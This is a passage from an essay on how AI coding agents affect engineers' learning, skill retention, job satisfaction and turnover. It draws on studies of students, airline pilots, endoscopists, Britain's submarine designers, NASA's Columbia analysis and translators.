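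Requiring the learner to do something with the answer may work better. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a trial in which 78 students and recent graduates of short coding courses had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. One group worked by hand, one had unrestricted use of an AI that wrote code into their files, and one had the same AI behind an "explanation gate". Each time the AI proposed a substantial piece of code, the gate group had to explain in their own words why it worked. A different AI model marked the explanation, asked guiding questions if it was poor, and blocked the code until the explanation was good enough. Learners needed 2.4 attempts on average.

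Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and introduced a fault into each participant's application. The program showed a course as booked before the database had confirmed the booking, so the course could disappear when the user reloaded the page. Like the lost update, this fault depends on timing. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| Group | Time to build (minutes) | Share of automatic checks passed | Repaired the fault without AI |
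|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 | 65% | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 | 92% | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with explanation gate | 65 | 89% | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate group built nearly as good a program as the unrestricted group, in less time than the people who worked by hand, and then repaired the fault almost as often as they did. Sankaranarayanan assigned people to the gate at random, so this result is much better evidence for the value of explaining code than Shen and Tamkin's patterns. The six unrestricted users who succeeded had also asked for more explanations on their own, about four each, compared with 0.4 among those who failed.

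However, the gate's standard question was how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the program keeps track of), and the planted fault was in that part of the program. Most of the gate users who repaired it said they knew where to look only because of the gate. A fault elsewhere would have been a fairer test of general understanding. The whole experiment also took place within two hours, and the participants were repairing programs they had just built.

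*AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, reports two trials of a system in which learners work through a realistic exercise alongside AI agents in roles such as explainer and mentor. The team preregistered both trials and used the same language model in both arms of each. Learners improved more in legal reasoning than people using an ordinary chatbot, and they solved more unfamiliar programming problems than people taught by AI in a more conventional way. Everyone in these trials had AI, so the results show that the AI's design matters but don't show whether learning with AI beats learning without it. Mayr also describes DBox, a tool that helps learners break a problem into steps and gives less help as they progress. The 24 people who tested it learned more with it than with the comparison tool.

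### How far the results reach

The effect is not limited to Trio, which is a small part of what a good engineer needs to know and can be looked up. The other experiments used C, Java and web programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports the effect outside programming too, in randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People scored higher while they had AI help, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Giving up early would hurt an engineer hunting for a difficult fault, which mostly involves trying things that fail.

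But many of these experiments tested what people knew about the thing they had just made. Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's own code from gaining a skill that carries over to other work. When researchers tested general programming ability in exams without AI, they mostly found little difference. The evidence that AI assistance weakens people's grasp of specific code is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse programmers. Reviewers need both kinds of knowledge, because engineers who program well but don't know their company's systems would still have trouble checking an agent's changes.

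Participants in these experiments also had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to work as fast as they could. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who handed mental work to a tool remembered less afterwards. The loss almost disappeared when people knew a memory test was coming and had to use the tool. Engineers who expect to maintain a system for years might similarly pay more attention. But participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment knew about the quiz and still scored lower with AI, and engineers with deadlines may be more like those participants.

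All the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, but GPT-4o could already write complete solutions to both Trio tasks, so a stronger model would have left participants with the same choice of whether to think. Newer models would probably widen the gap in some cases. For example, the model that Oertel and colleagues used failed one of their three tasks on all ten attempts when given only the task description, so participants had to work out what was wrong. But better models could explain code more clearly, which would help people who read the explanations.

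Apart from the courses, none of these experiments involved more than a few hours of work, and none gave professional engineers an agent and then tested what they had learned. Such a trial would be hard to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, about 35% and then 25% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more and more developers declined to join its productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who still agree may be unusual. Sankaranarayanan avoids this problem by comparing two groups that both used AI. A company could do the same by having half its new engineers explain each agent-written change before merging it, then testing everyone on unfamiliar code a year later.

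## What happens to skills that experienced engineers stop using

Experienced engineers who direct agents already have skills that beginners may never form, but may lose them through lack of practice. Psychologists have measured such losses many times in other kinds of work.

### How quickly skills fade and return

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 53 studies of people who had stopped practising. Performance had barely changed within a day of the last practice (d = −0.1), but after more than a year it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long did worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones.

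Long experience should help engineers retain skills they stop using. According to *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), retention depends heavily on overlearning, which means practising a skill beyond the point of first mastering it. A programmer with fifteen years of experience has practised many skills this way.

A test after a gap also misses part of what people keep. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long he needed to learn them again. He measured the saving:

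savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

Hermann Ebbinghaus found that relearning lists of nonsense syllables after a month took him about 21% less time than learning them had. Later researchers have found that relearning many practical skills is also usually faster than learning them was, even when someone seems to have forgotten nearly everything.

Suppose an engineer once needed 40 hours to learn to find timing faults like the lost update. After two years of leaving such code to agents, she fails a test on it, but 12 hours of practice bring her back to her old standard. Her savings in learning time are (40 − 12) / 40 = 70%. Practising for an hour a week to keep the skill would have taken about 100 hours over the two years. With these invented numbers, she is better off letting the skill lapse and relearning it, provided she knows when she needs it and has 12 hours to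 spare.

A reviewer may not know that she has lost a skill. She needs it when she reads a change that contains a lost update, but noticing the danger is part of what she has forgotten. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* warns that professionals may be unaware of how far their skills have slipped, and that they often play down the loss when asked.

### What engineers say about their own skills

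Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They still supervised it closely, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. One engineer estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job.

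Some employees worried about what the report calls the "paradox of supervision": engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills by relying on it. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in control rooms. One employee worried less about being unable to work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest, and said only someone with experience and judgment would have recognised the problem.

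Several people missed the incidental learning that comes with solving problems by hand. "There's a lot less of that going on", one said, because Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI, and so can no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory. An expert's knowledge can go out of date even if she forgets nothing, as it did for these engineers when their systems and tools changed and they did not learn the new parts.

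To stay sharp, some staff sometimes solve problems by hand that they know Claude could solve. Others think the loss doesn't matter. One was sure they were getting worse at software engineering but thought "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third said people worry about getting rusty only because they assume coding will go back to how it used to be. Some compared the change to the earlier move to higher-level programming languages.

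Research on relearning supports the engineer who expects the skills to come back, as long as the need for them is obvious. The argument that coding will never go back is about writing code, so it mostly misses the paradox, which is about judging code. The engineer who believes they have lost only minor skills may be right, but nobody has checked.

The survey has other limits. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting in internal chat channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, and it interviewed the first 53 who agreed. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The first question on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name, so staff were telling their employer, by name, what they thought of its main product. They were also unusual in having early access to the best tools, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

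Nobody appears to have published a direct test of professional engineers' unaided ability after months of working with agents. Vella and Blincoe followed the same engineers for six months but asked them only about their perceptions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the evidence on deskilling in software as industry telemetry and self-report, with no causal evidence yet. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, list skill atrophy among the harms of AI-assisted programming, but note that researchers have rarely rechecked a claim about it after enough time has passed.

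One result from outside engineering suggests the opposite. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre workers who had an AI assistant. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they did before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, though the gains were largest among novices.

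### Airline pilots without the computer

Pilots have worked with automation for decades, and they can show in a simulator what they still know. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in one and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots had about 17,800 flying hours each on average. Only two of them ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director works out the control movements for the pilot to make.)

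The pilots still handled the aircraft well. On the way in to the airport, flying by hand from the basic instruments, they left the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48. With the autopilot on, they never left the course and missed the speed by that much in 4 cases. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from point to point. Only one pilot finished without a serious error. The researchers also made instruments fail while the system that normally warns of such failures was off.

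| What went wrong | Pilots (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Could not tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Went below the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Followed a faulty compass display off the assigned heading | 6 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter off the assigned altitude | 12 |
| Followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off | 15 |

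Nearly all the pilots noticed each failure and said so, but they often failed to compare the faulty instrument with the others in the cockpit, work out which was wrong, and act on it. They still remembered how to tune a beacon, but had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

The same split appeared in 1971, when Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived well, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had got significantly worse. Engineering review uses hardly any hand-eye skill and consists mostly of the kind of thinking that faded in both studies, such as holding a model of the system in mind and working out which of two conflicting signs to believe.

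Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores to compare, so some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults, although all 16 volunteers said they had practised beacon navigation thoroughly in training but no longer did. The sample was also small.

The study suggests that supervising closely may help preserve skill. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the differences between them). Following what the computer is doing may preserve skill, or some pilots may simply be more attentive in every situation. If following along does preserve skill, engineers who read and question an agent's changes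 should lose less than those who approve them unread. But Casner and colleagues doubt that people can keep their minds on an automated system that seldom fails.

Seven of the pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think the courses may cover only a few familiar failures.

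### Endoscopists on the days without AI

The best-known evidence of AI making experts worse comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, with the date determining whether it was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after it. The 19 doctors studied had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

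The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

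Many researchers doubt that lost skill caused the drop. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, points out that three months is a very short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill. The doctors may have changed their habits instead. He also notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. That makes overwork a less likely explanation and a change in the patients a more likely one. For more than a third of the examinations, the records don't give the reason for the referral.

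*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that critics have also pointed to the secondary results, because the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the number still fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The detection rate fell by the same proportion, and the number of adenomas per examination is a noisier measure. The results for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, are a better argument. Doctors found as many as before (0.063 per examination against 0.062), so any decline was probably in spotting small growths.

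The results with AI raise a further doubt, because even with it switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. If the doctors had lost some unaided skill and the AI had made up for it, the rate should have been at least as high as before. The AI may have made up for only part of the loss, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, but the patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. The biggest drops were at the two centres that started with the highest rates, where some fall was likely anyway if the first three months had been unusually good.

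Norwegian researchers ran a trial with a different design, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

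| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more with AI, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Three experienced doctors improved and three got worse. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the lower end of the 95% interval was an odds ratio of 0.76, which corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23.1%, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

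Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's senior researchers, think both results may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. An effect that wears off when the AI is gone looks more like a habit of relying on it than a lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the Polish doctors had become less focused and motivated when working without AI, and in a reply to critics they called their work hypothesis-generating.

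van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter printed under the same title as the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere, as engineers do when they turn to design. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is missing or wrong.

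A habit of relying on AI would be easier for engineers to reverse than a lost skill, but it could do as much harm in the meantime. A reviewer who is used to an AI reviewer catching the obvious faults may check a change less carefully even when the AI has not examined it, and so miss a fault she still has the skill to find.

### Britain's submarine designers

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its people forget it, because they retire, move on or never teach it to anyone. Britain learned this when it designed the Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines.

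Designers had done most of their work on the Vanguard submarines, the class before Astute, by around 1990, and the government cancelled the next planned attack submarine when the Cold War ended. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness went on building Vanguards through most of the 1990s, but its designers had no new submarine to design for several years. Employment at the yard fell from about 14,500 in 1990 to under 6,000 in 1995. The Ministry of Defence's naval architects had led the design of earlier classes, but for Astute the ministry gave that responsibility to a private company, GEC-Marconi, under a 1997 contract. The ministry cut its technical staff and kept mainly the jobs of specifying the submarine and checking progress from a distance.

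The trouble became obvious after construction started in 2001. The yard was short of finished drawings, and designers were struggling with new 3D modelling software. By the end of 2002 BAE Systems, which had taken over the project, had admitted to long delays and heavy losses. By 2009, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee, the first three submarines were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget.

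Recovery required more money and outside expertise. In 2003 the government agreed to put in another £430 million and BAE £250 million. Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines throughout, sent experienced designers and managers. The ministry also put more of its own people back into the yard. HMS Astute entered service in 2010. In 2006, when the government set out its plans to replace the Vanguard submarines, it cited the risk of losing design skills again as one reason not to wait.

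*Learning from Experience* (Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, 2011), from the research organisation RAND, traces the problems to several causes besides the gap in design work. The lead contractor was new to submarines, the design software was new to the yard, and the ministry had reduced its involvement too much. Lost skill therefore can't explain the whole overrun, and RAND did not test anybody's ability before and after the gap.

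This case most resembles AI in how long the loss stayed hidden. The yard kept building submarines from existing designs, much as a company's software can keep working for years after its engineers have stopped understanding it. The ministry also found that it had too few people who had ever designed a submarine to check a design properly. But Britain had stopped designing submarines altogether, whereas a company that uses agents produces new designs every day, and its engineers can study them. Practising on code also costs much less than practising on a submarine.

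Companies that use agents may be worse off than Britain was in one respect. Britain could borrow designers from Electric Boat because those designers had kept in practice. If most software companies hand implementation to agents at about the same time, none of them will have experienced builders to lend, and a company in trouble will depend on better agents to recover.

### NASA and its contractors

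NASA always paid companies to do most of its work, but during the Apollo moon programme its own engineers also built hardware. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, they built the first stages of the first two Saturn V rockets before Boeing took over production.

By the time of the space shuttle, NASA's engineers were doing much less of this. In 1996 NASA gave the day-to-day running of the shuttle to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that the programme's workforce, including contractors, had shrunk from about 30,000 to about 17,500 in a decade. NASA's remaining engineers had moved from close oversight of the work towards what the agency called "insight", which mostly meant monitoring the contractors' performance.

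In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during Columbia's launch and hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors had to judge the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. They used Crater, a program that estimates how deeply debris will cut into the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Its makers had calibrated it on fragments of up to 3 cubic inches. The team's estimate for the foam was up to 1,920 cubic inches, and

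1,920 / 3 = 640

so they were using the program on an object that they thought could be 640 times larger than any it was known to work for. The Boeing engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Texas, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced people in California.

The Crater program predicted that the foam would cut all the way through the tile. The team knew that the program usually overestimated damage and concluded that the real damage would be less. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Months later, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, and it punched a hole about 40 centimetres across.

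NASA took two and a half years to fly a shuttle again. It set up an engineering centre to run tests and analyses independently of the shuttle programme, and it gave engineers outside the programme more authority over technical decisions. The fuel tank shed a large piece of foam on the next flight, so NASA did not fly another shuttle for a year.

Lost expertise explains only part of the accident. Engineers suspected serious damage and asked for photographs of the wing from orbit, but managers did not get them. The board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and engineers with more hands-on experience would still have had to persuade the same managers. Contractors also differ from AI agents because they build up their own expertise and can take it to another employer.

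The Crater episode is a closer match. Someone with little experience of the tool had to interpret its results in a situation it was not made for. The team knew that Crater tended to overestimate damage, so they dismissed a correct warning, although the people who knew the tool best still worked for the same company. A software company that keeps a few senior engineers in reserve could have the same problem, since a reviewer has to recognise that a change is unusual before she thinks of asking them.

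## Job satisfaction and whether engineers leave

A company can keep experienced engineers in reserve only if they want to stay. The last claim in the argument is that people who became engineers to build things will leave once agents do the building. Before leaving, an engineer has to enjoy her work less, decide to look for another job, and find one she prefers. Some people stop at each step, so a large drop in enjoyment may lead to few departures. Suppose that working through agents makes 10 more of every 100 engineers unhappy, that 3 of those 10 start looking for another job, and that 1 of the 3 leaves within a year. If 10 in 100 would have left anyway, the company now loses 11. This invented example illustrates why evidence about enjoyment is weak evidence about resignations.

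### Faster work with less concentration

Vella and Blincoe asked software engineers twice, six months apart, how AI assistants had affected their productivity and three parts of their experience of work. Both times, 84% said they had become more productive. The table shows the experience ratings of the 94 people who answered both times, on a scale from 1 (AI makes it much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning no change.

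| Part of the experience | October 2024 | April 2025 | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and usefulness of feedback | 3.73 | 3.95 | 33% | 18% |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 | 19% | 29% |
| Concentration | 3.54 | 3.36 | 27% | 35% |

Only the improvement in feedback was statistically significant. The averages for mental effort and concentration fell but stayed above 3, so the typical engineer still thought AI helped with both.

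Vella and Blincoe nevertheless describe engineers' experience as eroding. Their best evidence is that the share of people who rated at least one of the three as worse with AI rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to about 25. The most common complaint in this group was about concentration, and the share who made it rose from 54% to 76%. One participant had "less 'in the zone' time" because they switched tasks while the AI wrote code. The real decline may be larger, since people who had come to dislike AI were probably less likely to fill in a second questionnaire, and the study excluded those who had stopped using it. Changes in people's experience were also unrelated to changes in how productive they felt, so a manager who watches only output could easily miss the problem.

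Mali and colleagues surveyed people more than a year later, when agents were common, and found larger differences. Agreement with the statement "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed" averaged 4.25 out of 5 for programming without AI and 3.02 with it. The averages for talking through technical problems with colleagues were 4.00 without AI and 3.06 with it. They suggest that focus suffers because an agent may work for seconds or hours, and the engineer turns to something else in the meantime.

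The most experienced people reported the biggest change. Across all 26 statements, with the negative ones reversed, people with at least five years of programming experience rated work with AI 0.64 points lower than work without it, compared with 0.10 points lower for people with less experience. For the eight people with more than fifteen years, the gap was 0.92. Some of this could be nostalgia, because they were comparing their current work with their memories of past work. Expectations also seem to affect the ratings. Nine people who had never programmed with AI expected it to greatly reduce how much original code they wrote and how many bugs they fixed, while those who used it reported almost no change in either.

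Neither Mali and colleagues nor Vella and Blincoe measured job satisfaction. But deep focus is a large part of what many programmers like about programming. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 684 open-source developers in which about 73% said they always or frequently lost track of time while programming. Vella and Blincoe point out that their engineers were constantly directing and correcting the AI instead of watching a machine that seldom needed them, which is one reason to expect less misery than Bainbridge saw in control rooms. This reason applies less to someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

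### Liking the tool and liking the job

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks developers every year whether they are happy at work. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 33% of 18,876 respondents said they were unhappy, 45% said they were complacent, and 22% said they were happy. A year earlier, Stack Overflow reported that 28% were unhappy and 24.5% were happy.

The drop coincides with the spread of agents, but agents don't explain the longer record well. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the share of developers who were happy rose from 20% to 24% during a year in which many developers took up AI tools. Even after the drop, a slightly larger share was happy in 2026 than in 2024, though different people answer the survey each year. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) attributes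 only some of the change in developers' work to AI. It also mentions layoffs and a much harder search for jobs, which would make people unhappy whether AI or humans wrote the code.

Most developers like AI tools. In the 2026 survey, 62% had a favourable view of AI. The figure was 71% among people who used it daily, though people who like AI are also more likely to use it every day. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which combines a survey with logs of what developers did, reports that 71% of those surveyed were satisfied with AI coding tools and 11.3% were dissatisfied. These figures don't establish how engineers feel about their work, because an engineer can rate a tool highly for speed and still dislike the job it leaves her with.

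Feng, Afroz and Sarma surveyed 442 professional developers for *From Gains to Strains* (2025) and modelled how AI adoption relates to burnout, using a theory that people burn out when a job's demands outgrow the resources it gives them, such as support and training. Bilić Arar (2026) summarises the results in *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists*. Developers who reported heavier workloads and more pressure from their organisation because of AI were more burnt out, and role, seniority and company size made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said their employer gave them no meaningful support in learning to use the tools. One developer was getting through "mountains of work" but said, "I am losing my passion for the work".

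Bilić Arar uses this study in an article arguing mainly that engineers resign over identity, not workload. The study fits that claim poorly, since workload was one of the two strongest influences on burnout. If engineers are burning out because managers expect twice the output, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, employers could help by lowering targets, even if agents still wrote all the code. Lower targets would help much less if engineers are unhappy because they no longer build. The study is a survey, so it can't show whether pressure or burnout comes first. People who are already exhausted may also feel more pressure.

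Reactions also vary more than average ratings show. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) surveyed tech workers in general and found that about half felt AI had made them more capable and confident, while the other half felt less sure of their value. This split predicted how people felt about their careers better than role, seniority or company size did. Burnout rose by 11 points in a year, according to the results published in Lenny's Newsletter (2026). But the half who felt less sure worried about whether there was still a place for them, which is a fear of losing the job more than a dislike of it.

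### Engineers who would rather not write the code

Some engineers discover that they never cared much about writing code. In Anthropic's staff survey, one person who had always thought they enjoyed coding realised that they enjoyed what they got out of it. Such people should be happier with agents, which give them more finished software for the same effort. In Mali and colleagues' survey, however, the average rating for a statement about solving problems that directly matter to users or a project was 4.00 with AI and 4.31 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but respondents did not feel that AI had brought them closer to results that matter.

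There is better evidence that engineers are glad to be rid of dull tasks. Mali and colleagues describe a survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues, who asked about five kinds of work. The programmers most wanted to hand over writing tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least, and were least willing to hand over building new features, which they enjoyed most. This suited engineers while AI tools mainly filled in routine code and engineers could choose what to delegate. Agents now build features too, and an engineer with a target to meet may have little choice about using them.

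Mali and colleagues cite an older survey of more than 2,000 developers in which the most frequent causes of unhappiness were getting stuck on a problem, time pressure and bad code. They found no clear sign that AI reduces the first two. Their own respondents rushed to meet deadlines about as much with AI as without it, and were slightly more likely with AI to be unable to work out why a program was failing, though this difference was not significant.

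In the Trio experiment, people with and without an assistant enjoyed the task about equally. This counts against the idea that programming without writing code is less pleasant. But someone may be happy to let an assistant write a timer once and still tire of such work after two years. Vella and Blincoe's participants also said that AI made them more willing to try unfamiliar tools, and the enjoyment of trying them may last longer because there are always more to try.

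### From wanting to leave to leaving

Stated intentions are a poor guide to departures, and unhappiness is a poor guide to intentions. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers were not looking for a new job, although three quarters of those in a job called themselves complacent or unhappy. Even if every one of the happy 24% was among the people not looking, that leaves about 22% of developers who were not happy and still weren't looking. (This is approximate, because the two questions may have had slightly different respondents.)

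Bilić Arar's evidence on actual resignations comes from Annie Vella, Blincoe's co-author. She describes several engineers at one company who resigned at the same time. Some hoped the role would go back to what it was, and others left the industry. Vella has also spoken to engineers who question their choice of career. These accounts show that AI can contribute to resignations, but not how often it does. To estimate that, we would need to know how many engineers the company had, how many normally left in a year, and how many left at similar companies that used AI less.

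None of these surveys tracked who resigned, so none isolates any effect of AI on resignations. Vella and Blincoe leave turnover to future research. They cite older studies that found engineers with a better experience of their work were more likely to stay, but those studies predate widespread AI use, and the old patterns may not hold. In Vella and Blincoe's own data, the correlation between concentration and perceived productivity fell from 0.49 to 0.20 in six months.

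A proper test would compare resignations between teams that received agents at different times, and it would need a lot of people. Suppose that 10% of engineers normally leave in a year and that agents raise this to 11%, as in the invented example above. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

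engineers in each group. If agents raised departures to 15%, about 680 in each group would be enough. A single large employer could therefore detect an exodus in its own personnel records, but it would probably miss a slow leak.

### Why few resignations may not mean contentment

Whether engineers resign depends on what other jobs are available. Stack Overflow contrasts the years before 2020, when developers could get a job offer with little effort, with a market where people advertise for months that they are looking for work. If 3 of a company's 100 engineers are looking for another job because of AI, and one of them would normally find one within a year, perhaps none will in a bad market. The company's turnover then looks normal even though just as many engineers are unhappy. If hiring picks up, engineers who have been dissatisfied for years may all resign within a short time. Junior engineers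 probably have the fewest alternatives, since companies have cut back on hiring them.

A better job market won't solve the problem for an engineer who misses building. People who dislike their manager can move to another company, but if most software companies use agents, a new employer will offer her much the same work. She would have to find an unusual employer or change profession, and give up some of the salary her experience earns. Many people in that position would stay and care less about the work. That is bad for reviewing, which depends on thinking carefully about where a change might fail.

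The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who said they worked in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year, but this is not clear evidence that people are escaping their jobs. The proportion describing themselves as freelancers, contractors or self-employed stayed about the same, so much of the jump may come from who answered or how they read the question. Some of the people working alone may have lost their jobs. Stack Overflow thinks agents may be helping developers to set up on their own. If so, those developers left to build more with agents, which is close to the opposite of what the argument predicts.

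Departures can also change what surveys measure. Imagine a company with 50 engineers who love writing code, of whom 10% are happy, and 50 who mainly care about results, of whom 35% are happy. Overall, 22.5% are happy. If a fifth of the first group and a twentieth of the second leave each year and the company replaces nobody, then after five years about 16 of the first group and 39 of the second remain. The happy share is now

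(16.4 × 0.10 + 38.7 × 0.35) / 55.1 ≈ 27.6%

Average job satisfaction has risen by five points although nobody has become happier, and the company has lost two thirds of the people who had the most reason to keep practising by hand. Engineers who enjoy writing code are not necessarily the best at finding faults in it, but they are the most likely to have kept writing it for years. Mali and colleagues' results suggest that long-serving engineers feel the change most, although they may also have the most to lose by leaving. New recruits might restore the headcount. Mali and colleagues speculate that work with agents could attract different people to the profession, who would not have the old job to compare it with.

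### Translators who became correctors

Translators went through a similar change before generative AI. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how better machine translation moved much of the market from writing translations to correcting a machine's drafts. This work, which the industry calls post-editing, went from a fringe activity to a central one. Rajpal treats translation as a completed precedent for what is now happening to programmers, especially freelancers.

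Clients paid less for the new role. They treated post-editing as a discounted form of translation, on the view that repairing a text takes less effort than writing one. Rajpal argues that it can take more, because a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is hard to spot. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, which comes to $50. If post-editing pays 6 cents a word, she has to check

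50 / 0.06 ≈ 830

words an hour to earn the same. If careful checking lets her do only 700, she earns $42, and she can get back to $50 only by checking less carefully. The rates here are invented, but any discount that exceeds the time saved has this effect. It pushes people towards quick approval, and it makes the work least attractive to those who take it most seriously.

Rajpal's position paper has no data of its own on translators' pay or on how many of them left. It relies on a 2024 study by Sakamoto and Bawa Mason of how translation agencies think about fair prices as its evidence for the discount. Its evidence on freelancers in general is firmer. It cites Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in the kinds of work generative AI could affect most won fewer contracts and earned less, and that a top rating did not protect them. In interviews for Rajpal's unpublished study, freelancers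 said that clients now generate routine work themselves and pay less to have it corrected than they once paid for original work.

These freelancers earned less because clients offered them less work and lower rates. Any who then quit would be leaving for a different reason from the engineers in Vella's account, who could have kept their jobs. The remedies differ too, since more interesting work won't keep someone who can't earn enough to live on.

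Salaried engineers are better protected than freelancers for now. An employer can't easily cut their pay by the line, and Rajpal notes that they also have training and a culture of code review that freelancers lack. But employers could still come to see reviewing as the easy part of the job and promote people for other work. They would also find it hard to reward careful reviewers, since an approval without comments looks the same whether or not anyone read the change.

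## Who pays to train junior engineers

A company that loses experienced engineers has to replace them, either by hiring people trained at another company or by training juniors itself. Companies have usually paid for that training indirectly. A junior engineer fixes small bugs, writes tests and adds minor features for a modest wage, while a senior engineer reviews her work and answers her questions. The company gets its simple work done cheaply, and the junior accepts lower pay in exchange for what she learns.

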